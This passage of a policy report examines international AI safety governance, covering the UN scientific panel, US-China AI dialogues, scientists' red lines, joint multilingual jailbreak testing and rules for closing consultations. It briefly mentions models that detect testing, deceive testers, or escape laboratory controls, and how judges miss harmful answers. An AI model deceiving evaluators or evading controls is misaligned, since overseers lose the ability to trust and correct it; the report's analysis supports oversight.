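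Disagreement among the members is harder for readers to see. The panel's job includes documenting scientific disagreement, but the report presents a "broad consensus", with no member expected to endorse every point. Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", meaning the minimum that all members could accept. A negotiator may need to know how many members had stronger concerns. The report could read the same whether 30 of the 40 members thought a danger urgent or all 40 were mildly worried.

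The report is more open about gaps in knowledge. It says, for example, that scientists cannot yet draw confident conclusions about AI's effect on jobs or about how far AI could help terrorists create a pandemic. But Tucker and colleagues also ask why it gives so much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which are research interests of some prominent panel members. If the panel published how it chose its subjects, that would help answer them and make the safety findings harder to dismiss.

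The UN had already given assurances that answer part of this criticism. Members must disclose their interests, and the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the United Nations. According to the report, members have also promised not to take instructions from any government. These assurances largely settle the concern that governments could edit the findings, as they can edit the IPCC's summary. The concern about private interests remains, because disclosure to the UN does not let the public check for conflicts.

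Oweke reports that governments did not want the UN's technology office to run the panel's secretariat and preferred to draw on several UN agencies. The office still coordinates it, with staff from other agencies. Drafting staff answer to the panel on content, which reduces the risk of interference, but Tucker and colleagues want a clearer separation because the office has its own policy goals.

### Scientists and diplomats on separate tracks

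Even a fully trusted report needs a way to reach negotiators. Rebecca Finlay and Paula Bogantes Zamora, who led the Geneva session on safe AI, argue that scientists and diplomats work "on separate tracks, with no structured way to talk to one another". They want a formal channel from the panel into the Dialogue's negotiations before the New York session in May 2027.

Their diagnosis needs a small qualification, because the panel presents its findings at every Dialogue and can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. Its co-chairs also took questions from governments in New York on 19 June. But governments still seem to lack a regular exchange with the panel while they are writing a text, in which a negotiator can ask what a proposed rule would achieve and get an answer in time to change the rule.

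The 2026 calendar left little time for such an exchange. Consultations for the Geneva meeting began in January, before the panel had any members. Governments received the panel's report on 1 July, five days before the meeting opened and after the co-chairs had chosen the themes. If the comprehensive report appears equally late in 2027, governments may draft most of their common understandings without it.

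Finlay and Bogantes Zamora also propose that the UN compile a common baseline for safety from existing documents, including the OECD's AI principles, the G7's Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments and technical standards. Negotiators could then see whether an existing promise already covered a problem the panel identified.

They also want to make participation more equal, and would model their proposed trust fund on the IPCC's. A few countries would jointly run regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under regulators' supervision, and those countries would share the results. Financial regulators already cooperate this way through the Global Financial Innovation Network. Sandboxes could show how a rule works in practice, which a review of published research often cannot.

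In a related proposal from November 2026, New York University's Center on International Cooperation called on the new co-chairs to use the panel's work as a "trusted scientific compass" for the consultations and the structure of the second Dialogue. The co-chairs would then have the evidence when they choose their themes, before the panel's formal presentation. But choosing AI safety as a theme would not specify what governments have to decide about it.

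The panel has offered in its report to "take on new tasks as set by Member States", which gives governments a way to close that gap. The co-chairs could collect a few technical questions from governments and ask the panel to answer them in a thematic brief. They would have to be selective, because the panel has 40 members, meets mostly online and cannot advise on every sentence of a draft.

### Turning a finding into a question

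On 1 July the panel warned that current safeguards "cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities", in the words of a United Nations press release. A vote on that sentence would not be useful, because governments could all agree with it and still not know what to do next.

The co-chairs could start by choosing one specific gap. A suitable one in the report is that leading developers set their own risk thresholds for restricting models, and no outsider verifies the results. An obvious response would be to let an independent tester check a model before release. Governments would then need to separate the factual questions from the choices they have to make.

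| Question | Who answers |
|---|---|
| What dangers do developers' own tests miss? | The panel |
| What access would an outside tester need, and how long would a check take? | The panel |
| How long a delay is acceptable in return for a safer release? | Governments |
| May a company release a model if the result is unclear? | Governments |

The panel could answer in conditional terms, without telling governments to adopt a testing rule. It might report that if testers can only put questions to a model, they are likely to miss some forms of deception, and that access to the model's internal workings would help them detect more. It could also say how confident its members are and where they disagree.

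The choice of options could still be political. If the panel assessed only compulsory testing, the United States might reasonably complain that the panel had prejudged the matter. Governments should therefore submit the options themselves, and the panel should assess compulsory testing, a voluntary scheme and the existing arrangements by the same criteria.

With the brief in hand by March 2027, the co-chairs could put this question to governments:

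*Will your government require frontier developers on its territory, from 1 January 2028, to let an independent tester check whether a model has crossed the developer's published risk threshold before release?*

Each government that agrees would name a tester by 1 October 2027, and the rule would bind only those governments. A diplomat could send the question to a minister and get an answer, but it is much narrower than the panel's warning. Agreement would not fix other weaknesses, including thresholds that a company had set too high.

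The text would also have to specify what happens after an unclear test result. Some models can detect when they are being tested, so a good result may not prove that a model is safe. The panel can estimate how often testers are likely to be fooled, but governments would have to decide whether the developer must wait for better evidence or may release the model and report any problems afterwards.

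## Talks that bring technical experts and officials together

A written brief covers only the questions that governments thought to ask beforehand. When negotiators and experts meet, a negotiator can ask a follow-up question at once, and an expert can warn that nobody knows how to test for something a draft requires. Governments and scientists have held such talks in several forms since 2023, with very different results. The talks between the United States and China, which have the most at stake, began badly.

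### The Geneva talks of May 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their governments' first talks on AI. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) explains that the two sides had prepared for different conversations. The United States brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail. China sent foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls on advanced AI chips.

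If an American specialist asked how Chinese laboratories check whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, a Chinese diplomat would probably not know and might have no authority to find out. If the diplomat then asked when Washington would relax its chip controls, the specialist could not answer either, because other officials decide that. Both questions are reasonable, but the people who could answer them were not at the meeting. Briefing the diplomats better would have solved only part of the problem, because the governments also disagreed about the meeting's purpose.

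In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also report that the discussion drifted into politics and trade. They say it was about military AI, which suggests that its purpose is unclear even to American analysts. They also say that Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the US team.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* disputes that the American side was well equipped. It argues that the channel failed mainly because it relied on generalist diplomats and White House security staff, without institutions that could evaluate frontier models. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the talks for China. This account is compatible with Singer's if the American team included specialists but the offices in charge could not test models themselves.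 However, Singer's account implies that China could have fixed much of the problem by sending different people, while Asia Society's implies that both governments needed to bring in their technical institutions.

Chinese accounts are more positive about Geneva. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes the exchange as in-depth, professional and constructive, and does not mention a mismatch. It also treats chip controls as the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in talks about AI. If Washington asks for cooperation on safety while restricting China's hardware, Beijing may suspect that safety is another way to slow a competitor. In that view, the Chinese delegation was raising the main issue.

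This suspicion also affects purely technical offers. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who supports exchanging methods for evaluating models but says China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Chinese experts could therefore resist a finished American testing standard even if they liked its contents.

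### The nuclear understanding and the pause

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. aisafetychina credits the Geneva talks with producing this agreement. The timing fits, but the presidents' advisers could have reached it through ordinary diplomatic contacts. A draft passed from the Geneva delegations to the leaders would confirm that the talks produced it.

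MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither government made its policy conditional on the other's. They think both sides already considered human control a good idea and negotiated only when and how to announce it. If so, the understanding had little depth, but it could still be a useful starting point. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants to extend it to Britain, France and Russia, and to add detailed methods for assessing the risks of AI in nuclear command systems.

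The second round of talks never took place. Fudan University dates the standstill to the start of Donald Trump's second term in early 2025, and Asia Society says the State Department post that helped lead the Geneva delegation disappeared in the same transition. The channel had depended on a few political appointees, so it had no permanent staff to continue it when they left.

### The return to talks in 2026

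In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, which gave the US and Chinese governments a new reason to talk. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May, and on 19 May China's foreign ministry announced that they had agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. He expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18 weeks.

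On 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent told reporters that they had focused on trade and AI, according to a Reuters story in The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry later called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Official talks had resumed, but as part of a trade negotiation led by economic officials.

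MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended nearly the opposite in July. They wanted technical experts from the relevant agencies to attend alongside senior officials, and they wanted to keep AI risks separate from export controls. That is hard when the same two people are responsible for both. But Bessent and He have much more political authority than the officials who met in Geneva, and their meeting led to an agreement within a week.

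During Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, he and Trump agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the same two agreements but uses "artificial intelligence". Neither government's announcement mentions a signed pact, although some news aggregators have reported one. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough at the summit, although analysts thought the new working groups could help prevent disputes from escalating.

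### What counts as an incident

The White House did not define an AI incident. At the New York talks, according to Stan, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Those alerts might not cover a model that escapes a laboratory's controls without attacking anything, even though such an escape would be an important warning.

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (*What the November US-China AI dialogue will discuss*), by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes a more detailed arrangement. The two sides would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to include, and what happens if a government fails to report one. People involved in the Chinese negotiations told the outlet that they had very little time in September, so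 they planned to take up specific issues in November.

These questions need both technical experts and officials. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that one side could mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack, aisafetychina reports. This could happen if, for example, an AI agent run by a Chinese company malfunctioned and started probing an American payment network. Technical experts can work out which records would help distinguish a malfunction from an attack, but officials have to decide whether to hand over those records, which might reveal how the company's systems work.

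### The missing November round

Both governments had promised another exchange by November. On 8 October, a journalist asked a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson when it would take place and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson referred the journalist to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* (*When will the US-China AI dialogue first meet?*). ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

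Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. A day later Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him applying this first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" military operations, which is a much narrower rule. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no military agreement, but reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The two accounts do not contradict each other, but until the governments publish a common text, Bessent's statement is the only evidence of the military agreement.

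Neither account mentions a separate meeting of experts. Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) (*What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?*), dated 24 November, still describes the next round as scheduled for that month. The leaders' meeting is therefore poor evidence that anyone exchanged testing methods. Abiri argues that an incident channel helps only after something goes wrong, so the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

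Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The presidents still discussed AI safety, which is some evidence that talks can continue during a dispute over chips. However, a conversation between presidents requires less trust than showing a rival how to test a dangerous model.

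### Experts without authority

Even a well-chosen delegation may be unable to keep its promises. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where the people who know how to test frontier models usually have no power to require tests, and the people with power over security policy cannot run them.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most testing expertise in the government, but its agreements with developers are voluntary. It also has little protection from politics. In April 2026, the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his previous job at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations while the government implemented that month's executive order. China divides responsibility among its internet regulator, several ministries and the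 military, and no body has clear authority to evaluate frontier risks.

A useful delegation would therefore need someone who has tested a model and someone with the authority to order a test, and they would have to agree beforehand on what they may share. Singer suggests that the two sides could discuss how to organise red teams, which deliberately try to make a model misbehave. He says they should not reveal either the prompts they use to extract sensitive information or specialised biological knowledge that could increase the danger. He wants the US government to prepare with frontier developers, who know the systems best, while allowing for the companies' own interests.

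Cyberattacks are an obvious first subject for talks given Bessent's concern about criminals and terrorists, but Asia Society warns that American accusations of Chinese hacking make them especially sensitive. It thinks misuse of AI for biological or nuclear weapons might be easier to discuss, because neither government wants such weapons to spread. The US Energy Department's nuclear security agency already has relevant experience, having tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a classified setting since 2024.

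American analysts also disagree about how ambitious the talks should be. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some limits on both countries' AI development. MacCarthy and Schonander prefer "parallel" action, in which each side shares its methods and then does what it considers sensible, without asking for anything in return. Parallel action is easier to sustain because it doesn't depend on concessions that either side could withdraw. But it helps little if each government thinks a safety delay is worthwhile only when the other accepts one too. Solving that problem requires a bargain, which would need far more political authority than an exchange between testers.

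### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Scientists from China and Western countries have held unofficial talks, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, since October 2023. They first met in England, then in Beijing in March 2024, Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025. Participants have included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, and Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the two major scientific reports on AI.

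Participants in these talks have agreed on more specific limits than governments have. In Beijing they proposed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, seek power in unauthorised ways, help unqualified people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or consistently deceive its designers or regulators about its behaviour. In Venice they called for national safety authorities to work together on model registration, incident reporting and emergency plans.

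Two months after the Beijing meeting, ministers at the Seoul summit warned about AI that replicates itself "without explicit human approval or permission". The scientists in Beijing had used nearly the same phrase, "without explicit human approval and assistance". This may be the clearest trace of their influence on an official text, but it does not prove that the ministers' staff copied the phrase, since researchers and companies were already discussing self-replicating AI and both groups could have drawn on that work. The ministers also called self-replication a risk to assess, whereas the scientists wanted to prohibit it. China did not sign the ministers' text, so its government was not committed to the wording, even though Chinese scientists had helped write the Beijing version.

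The Venice proposal on incident reporting also resembles the US-China channel of 2026, but the link is weaker here because two years passed between them and many other people had proposed similar systems.

### The Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is much less demanding than the Beijing red lines. It came out of an April 2025 conference hosted by Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. More than 100 people from 11 countries contributed, including researchers from American and Chinese universities and from leading AI companies.

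The participants agreed on research priorities but did not address what governments should require. The priorities are assessing a system's risks, building systems that behave as intended, and keeping control of them after release. A research agenda avoids the hardest disputes because a scientist can agree that better tests are needed without accepting that a government should make them compulsory. Competitors can also share some of the results safely. If a Chinese laboratory found a better way to detect that a model was hiding its abilities, an American company could use the method without giving the laboratory a better model.

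Its effect on policy is harder to see. The document does not commit any government or company to fund the research. A funding programme that adopted one of its priorities and cited it would be good evidence of influence, especially if American and Chinese funders then supported related projects. A speech welcoming the consensus would show only that an official knew about it.

### Joint tests by government institutes

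In December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United States had already dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute, and Britain had replaced it with "security". Because the network's members are public bodies, their technical staff can work together repeatedly and advise their own governments. The members come from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. China is not a member, which MacCarthy and Schonander regret.

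*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a joint test, led by Singapore's institute, of whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. The testers examined two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, French, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, and translated more than 6,000 prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

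Another AI model judged the answers, and human reviewers checked them. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The automated judge's reliability also varied, which matters because testers often use such judges to save time. A judge might mark an answer in Telugu as safe because it starts with a warning, while a human reader would notice the harmful instructions that follow. The testers concluded that they needed translations suited to local cultures, better instructions for the automated judge and clearer guidance for human reviewers.

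This is a modest form of practical cooperation. Institutes with different languages did joint work that none could easily have done alone, and they learned something about their own methods. Advocates of universal participation argue that local knowledge matters, and the results support that argument, although a network of ten members was enough to produce them.

The exercise has two important limits. First, it used open-weight models, so the testers did not need confidential access to an unreleased model, which is where joint work would be most valuable and most difficult. Second, the named participants include neither of the two countries with the most frontier developers. The United States is the only member of the network not named, but its absence does not prove a political decision, since an institute may miss an exercise for lack of staff.

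### What survives political conflict

| Process | Mandate | People | Confidentiality | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, 2024 | Presidents' agreement to talk | Diplomats and security officials, with some American specialists | Closed | No joint text |
| US-China dialogue, 2026 | Presidents' agreement; first held within trade talks | Led by economic officials | Closed; each side issues its own account | An agreed incident channel, without a published definition of an incident |
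| International Dialogues on AI Safety | None from governments | Mostly scientists | Private talks, public statements | Proposed red lines and emergency measures |
| Singapore Consensus | Conference hosted by Singapore | Researchers from universities, companies and public bodies | Published conclusions | Research priorities |
| Testing network | Agreement between public institutes | Technical staff | Published methods and results | Joint tests |

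One argument for narrow technical work is that it continued when official US-China talks stopped. During the pause, scientists from both countries contributed to the Singapore Consensus and met in Shanghai, and the testing network survived a change of government in Washington. Researchers can also reach similar conclusions without a formal agreement. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark considered the results similar to his company's. This testing probably did more to establish a shared view of the dangers than the Geneva meeting did.

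But these projects may have survived because they avoided what the governments were fighting over. None of them required a country to share an advanced chip, reveal an unreleased model or delay a product. Cooperation was much narrower on Mythos, a model that could find serious weaknesses in widely used software. Anthropic shared it with a group that grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June 2026, the US government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version with added safeguards, and later lifted the order only for Fable 5. MacCarthy and Schonander think Chinese access should not be on the agenda of the talks.

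The record of the official talks also suggests that domestic politics may threaten dialogue more than conflict between countries does. Personnel changes in Washington ended the Geneva channel, while new chip restrictions did not stop Trump and Xi from discussing AI safety. A narrow agenda does little to protect talks when a government replaces its own experts. The incident channel would therefore be more secure in a permanent agency with technical staff than with Bessent's small team at the Treasury, which may not last after he leaves.

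## How a consultation ends in a decision

The United States and China can define an AI incident as soon as they agree on a definition. If a hundred governments and a thousand outside advisers tried to write one together, they would need a rule for ending the discussion, because somebody would always have another objection.

### Six ways to close

Adopting a text and binding a government are separate steps. A conference can adopt a treaty by vote, but the treaty binds only the states that later consent to it. The table therefore shows separately who can block a text and whom it binds.

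| Rule | Who can block the text | Whom it binds | What happens to objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Any participating government | Nobody, unless the text is a treaty that governments then join | Drafters weaken the text until the objector accepts it, or the text fails |
| Majority vote | A minority large enough to deny the required share | Depends on the body; UN General Assembly resolutions on AI are only recommendations | The majority can ignore them |
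| Rough consensus | Anyone whose reason the group cannot answer | Only those who choose to use the result | The group must answer them, and a chair judges the answers |
| Chair's text | Nobody can stop the chair writing it, but adoption needs another rule | Nobody, until someone adopts it | The chair accepts them, rewords them or leaves them out |
| Delegated drafting | The authority that approves the draft | Depends on that authority's powers | The drafters weigh them and may publish reasons |
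| Opt-in agreement | Nobody, if enough others want to go ahead | Only those that join | Objectors stay out |

Organisers often combine these rules. A chair may write the draft, a thousand people may comment on it, and governments may then adopt it by consensus. The last step has the most influence, because a government that can block adoption can also demand changes to any part of the draft.

*Decision-making in international organizations* (Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues, 2022) compared the yearly growth in policy output of 30 organisations between 1980 and 2011. Output grew faster when members had given up vetoes and accepted majority decisions. Where majority voting was more extensive, access for non-governmental groups also went with higher output, which suggests that wide participation need not cause deadlock. But the study measured how much policy an organisation adopts, not whether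 its decisions change anything. Members that already agree on most things may also be more willing to accept majority voting, so the voting rule may not explain all of the difference.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments held their first expert meetings on them in 2014 and created a formal expert group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains.

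The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2025), records that in 2023 the parties asked the group for elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature". An "instrument" can be a treaty or a voluntary text, so governments that disagreed about whether it should be legally binding could all accept the task. The wording also postponed their main dispute for three years. Civil society groups could not follow those discussions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4*.

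The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, developed a "rolling text", a draft he revised from session to session. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026) reports that he discussed it with observers, including civil society groups, in January 2026. A single draft gives delegations something to support or correct. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 42 countries that considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and more than 70 a year later. Although the chair could build this support, he was unable to turn it into a decision.

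Governments had to make that decision at a five-day conference in Geneva in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted governments to negotiate a binding protocol. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covered the weapons. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

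*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how governments cut back the text. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday afternoon the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed to understand. Under the draft at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, governments would still "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 a.m. the draft said only that governments would "elaborate" an instrument. They have 2027 and 2028 to write it and will decide its legal force afterwards.

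Løvold edits a newsletter for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. The late sessions were closed, so outsiders cannot check each exchange, but JURIST and ABC News confirm the outcome. A government that disliked the text could have stayed silent and let Russia take the blame. A recorded vote would have shown every government's position.

The parties also need consensus on procedure, so one government can delay a decision about who may speak. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Diplomats had expected it to challenge the practice of letting observers such as the European Union speak, according to Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026).

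If all 98 states belonged to the convention and voted yes, they would make up 77% of its parties, well over two thirds. Some were only open to negotiating, so the real vote might have been closer. The majority could not have bound Russia or the United States anyway, and a treaty without the main arms producers might change little. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

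The governments that opposed a treaty had nothing to lose if the talks failed, because they could continue developing the weapons under existing law. The approaching end of the conference therefore put pressure only on the governments that wanted a treaty, and they made the concessions. Løvold expects the treaty's supporters to negotiate elsewhere, as opponents of anti-personnel mines did in the 1990s. The mines' opponents left the same convention's consensus process and agreed on a ban in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it.

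### Rough consensus among engineers

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, avoids requiring unanimity or taking votes. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014), also known as RFC 7282, explains that one stubborn person could stop the work if everyone had to agree, while a vote would let the majority ignore a good objection. Instead, a chair decides whether the group has properly considered and answered each objection. If it has, the chair can declare rough consensus even if the objector still disagrees.

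Suppose an engineer objects that protocol X is clumsy and that protocol Y would be simpler and more elegant. Others agree that Y is more elegant, but reply that they already have working code similar to X, and that an untested design might not work with other systems. The chair can move on because the group has weighed a real drawback against a greater risk. The chair could not have moved on if many people had only said that the objection was invalid.

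Resnick also advises chairs to ask "Can anyone not live with choice A?" rather than "Is everyone OK with choice A?" The first question is more likely to uncover serious problems, while the second invites people to say that they would have preferred something else. He considers it false consensus when an objector gives up from exhaustion, or when two objectors each drop a complaint in return for the other's silence. By that standard, the concessions in Geneva at 3:30 in the morning were capitulation, since nobody had answered the case for a treaty.

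The number of people on each side matters little under this rule. Five engineers who have found a flaw that nobody can answer may hold up a proposal that has a hundred supporters, and a company cannot win by sending a hundred employees to repeat its position. But the chair has considerable power, so participants need to be given reasons for each finding and a right of appeal.

Resnick acknowledges that many IETF practices conflict with his principles. A reviewer of his draft objected in *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013) that he was offering "fundamental enhancements" to the IETF's practice instead of clarifying it. The older guidelines let the group's "dominant view" prevail. RFC 7282 is therefore better evidence of how rough consensus could work than of how often it works that way.

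Governments could use this method for technical questions, such as which records help to distinguish a malfunctioning AI agent from a deliberate attack, because testers can check a disputed answer, much as engineers can run disputed code. The method works poorly when governments' interests conflict. A chair cannot prove to Russia that it should want less freedom to develop weapons, and Russia would not accept a chair's finding that others had answered its objection.

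### The EU code of practice

The European Union combined delegated drafting with opt-in signatures and backed both with a law. Its AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, gives providers of general-purpose AI models duties on safety, transparency and copyright, and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited model providers, other businesses, civil society groups, rightsholders and academics to help write the code.

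Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening session on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to chair four working groups. IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) counts 13 experts and more than 1,000 contributors by the end. The experts published three drafts, the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. They missed their target of May but published the final code on 10 July, less than a year after the call and three weeks before the duties took effect.

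The participants had no vote. The experts chose the wording, the Commission and a board of member states judged whether the code was adequate, and each company decided whether to sign. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the act, which reduces paperwork and legal uncertainty. A company that does not sign must still obey the act and show its compliance another way.

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. Meta declined to sign. The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21 companies, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. The Commission does not explain there why the numbers differ. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, are not on the list.

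The main dispute concerned companies' influence. In each drafting round, providers had their own workshops with the chairs as well as a place in the general sessions. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that industry participation significantly shaped the code, and cites Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati's article *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. The workshops had a practical purpose, because providers know what they can carry out, but they also gave the regulated companies an extra chance to argue for lighter duties. Because the drafts are public, researchers can trace which duties became weaker.

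Participants had two weeks to comment in writing after each meeting, which also favoured organisations with more staff. A large developer can assign lawyers to a draft for the whole period, but a charity's only policy officer may have other work. In May 2024, two months before the call, the Commission official Fabrizia Benini warned that short consultation periods keep out civil society and small companies, according to Digital Watch's *Unlocking Multistakeholder Cooperation within the UN System* (2024).

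The deadline worked because companies could not preserve the status quo by stalling, as governments could in the weapons talks. The duties would apply on 2 August 2025 with or without a code, and the act let the Commission write common rules itself if the code was late or inadequate. A company that stalled therefore risked losing a text it had helped to shape.

### The São Paulo guidelines and named stewards

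People who run wide consultations can also draw on general guidance, such as the São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines. Participants in NETmundial+10, an international meeting on internet governance, adopted them in 2024. According to Digital Watch's workshop report, they set out principles and steps for working together and making decisions. Under the guidelines, organisers should take account of unequal power, give participants the information they need to deliberate, and respect human rights and the rule of law.

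The guidelines also apply to talks in which only governments decide. According to Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #98 Discussing multistakeholder models in the Digital Society IWW* (2024), Avri Doria, an expert on these processes, told a panel that the guidelines encourage governments to use multistakeholder methods in such talks. Doria grades participation from consultation through cooperation and collaboration to implementation and oversight. Unlike Arnstein's ladder, which ranks control over a decision, this scale includes work after the decision, when outsiders might check whether governments keep their promises. Doria adds that groups with the same principles use different decision procedures, so organisers still have to choose a rule for making the final decision.

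Digital Watch's *From Principles to Practice* (2025) describes how Australia prepared for a UN review of digital policy. Officials ran workshops on how governments negotiate, then opened some of their drafting to a standing group of outsiders. At the same session, Jhalak Kakkar, who directs a research centre in Delhi, asked organisers to publish submissions, summaries, and the points on which participants agree and differ. Publishing these would let contributors see whether drafters had rejected an idea or overlooked it.

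Swiss voters rejected a law on electronic identity in a referendum after stakeholders complained that they had no proper part in preparing it. Jorge Cancio, a Swiss official, gave this as an example of what can happen when people feel excluded. People who feel excluded from a UN text have no equivalent of a referendum to stop it.

A week before the UN's first Global Dialogue, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) of the nonprofit AI Safety Asia proposed a way to continue its work between sessions. In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, they called for the meeting to end with a short list of workstreams, named and regionally balanced stewards, a reporting cycle and a formal route for outside evidence. One workstream would cover catastrophic risks and could commission independent technical assessments. They suggested drawing on the UN's Universal Periodic Review,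 in which governments regularly examine one another's human rights records.

With a named steward, governments would know whom to ask about unfinished work, and a reporting date would make it clear when a report was missing. But the proposal has no rule for adopting what a workstream produces, and the Dialogue's mandate has no voting rule. A single government could therefore block the incident reporting steward's draft in New York in May 2027, even if the draft were excellent.

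### An incident alert from open call to protocol

The thirty governments that wanted a 24-hour alert for AI incidents could combine these methods to adopt one. They would agree on the question, the dates and the two-thirds rule before anyone saw a draft. The rule would be easier to accept then, because no government would know yet which details it disliked.

| Date in 2027 | Step | Who is heard | Who decides | Where reasons appear |
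|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Open call | Anyone, including countries outside the thirty | The thirty governments set the terms | In the call |
| 15 February | First draft | Companies, hospitals, banks, researchers and civil society, in working groups | Five appointed drafters | In notes beside each article |
| 31 March | Comments close | Everyone, with paid help for small countries | Nobody yet | On a website with all submissions, minus security secrets |
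| 30 April | Second draft | People with unresolved objections | The chair, on technical points only | In a public list of objections and answers |
| 15 June | Vote | Governments | Ministers, by two thirds | In a record of each vote and its explanation |
| 1 September | Duty officers start | Operators who will receive alerts | Each government that voted yes | In a public list of governments with an officer in place |
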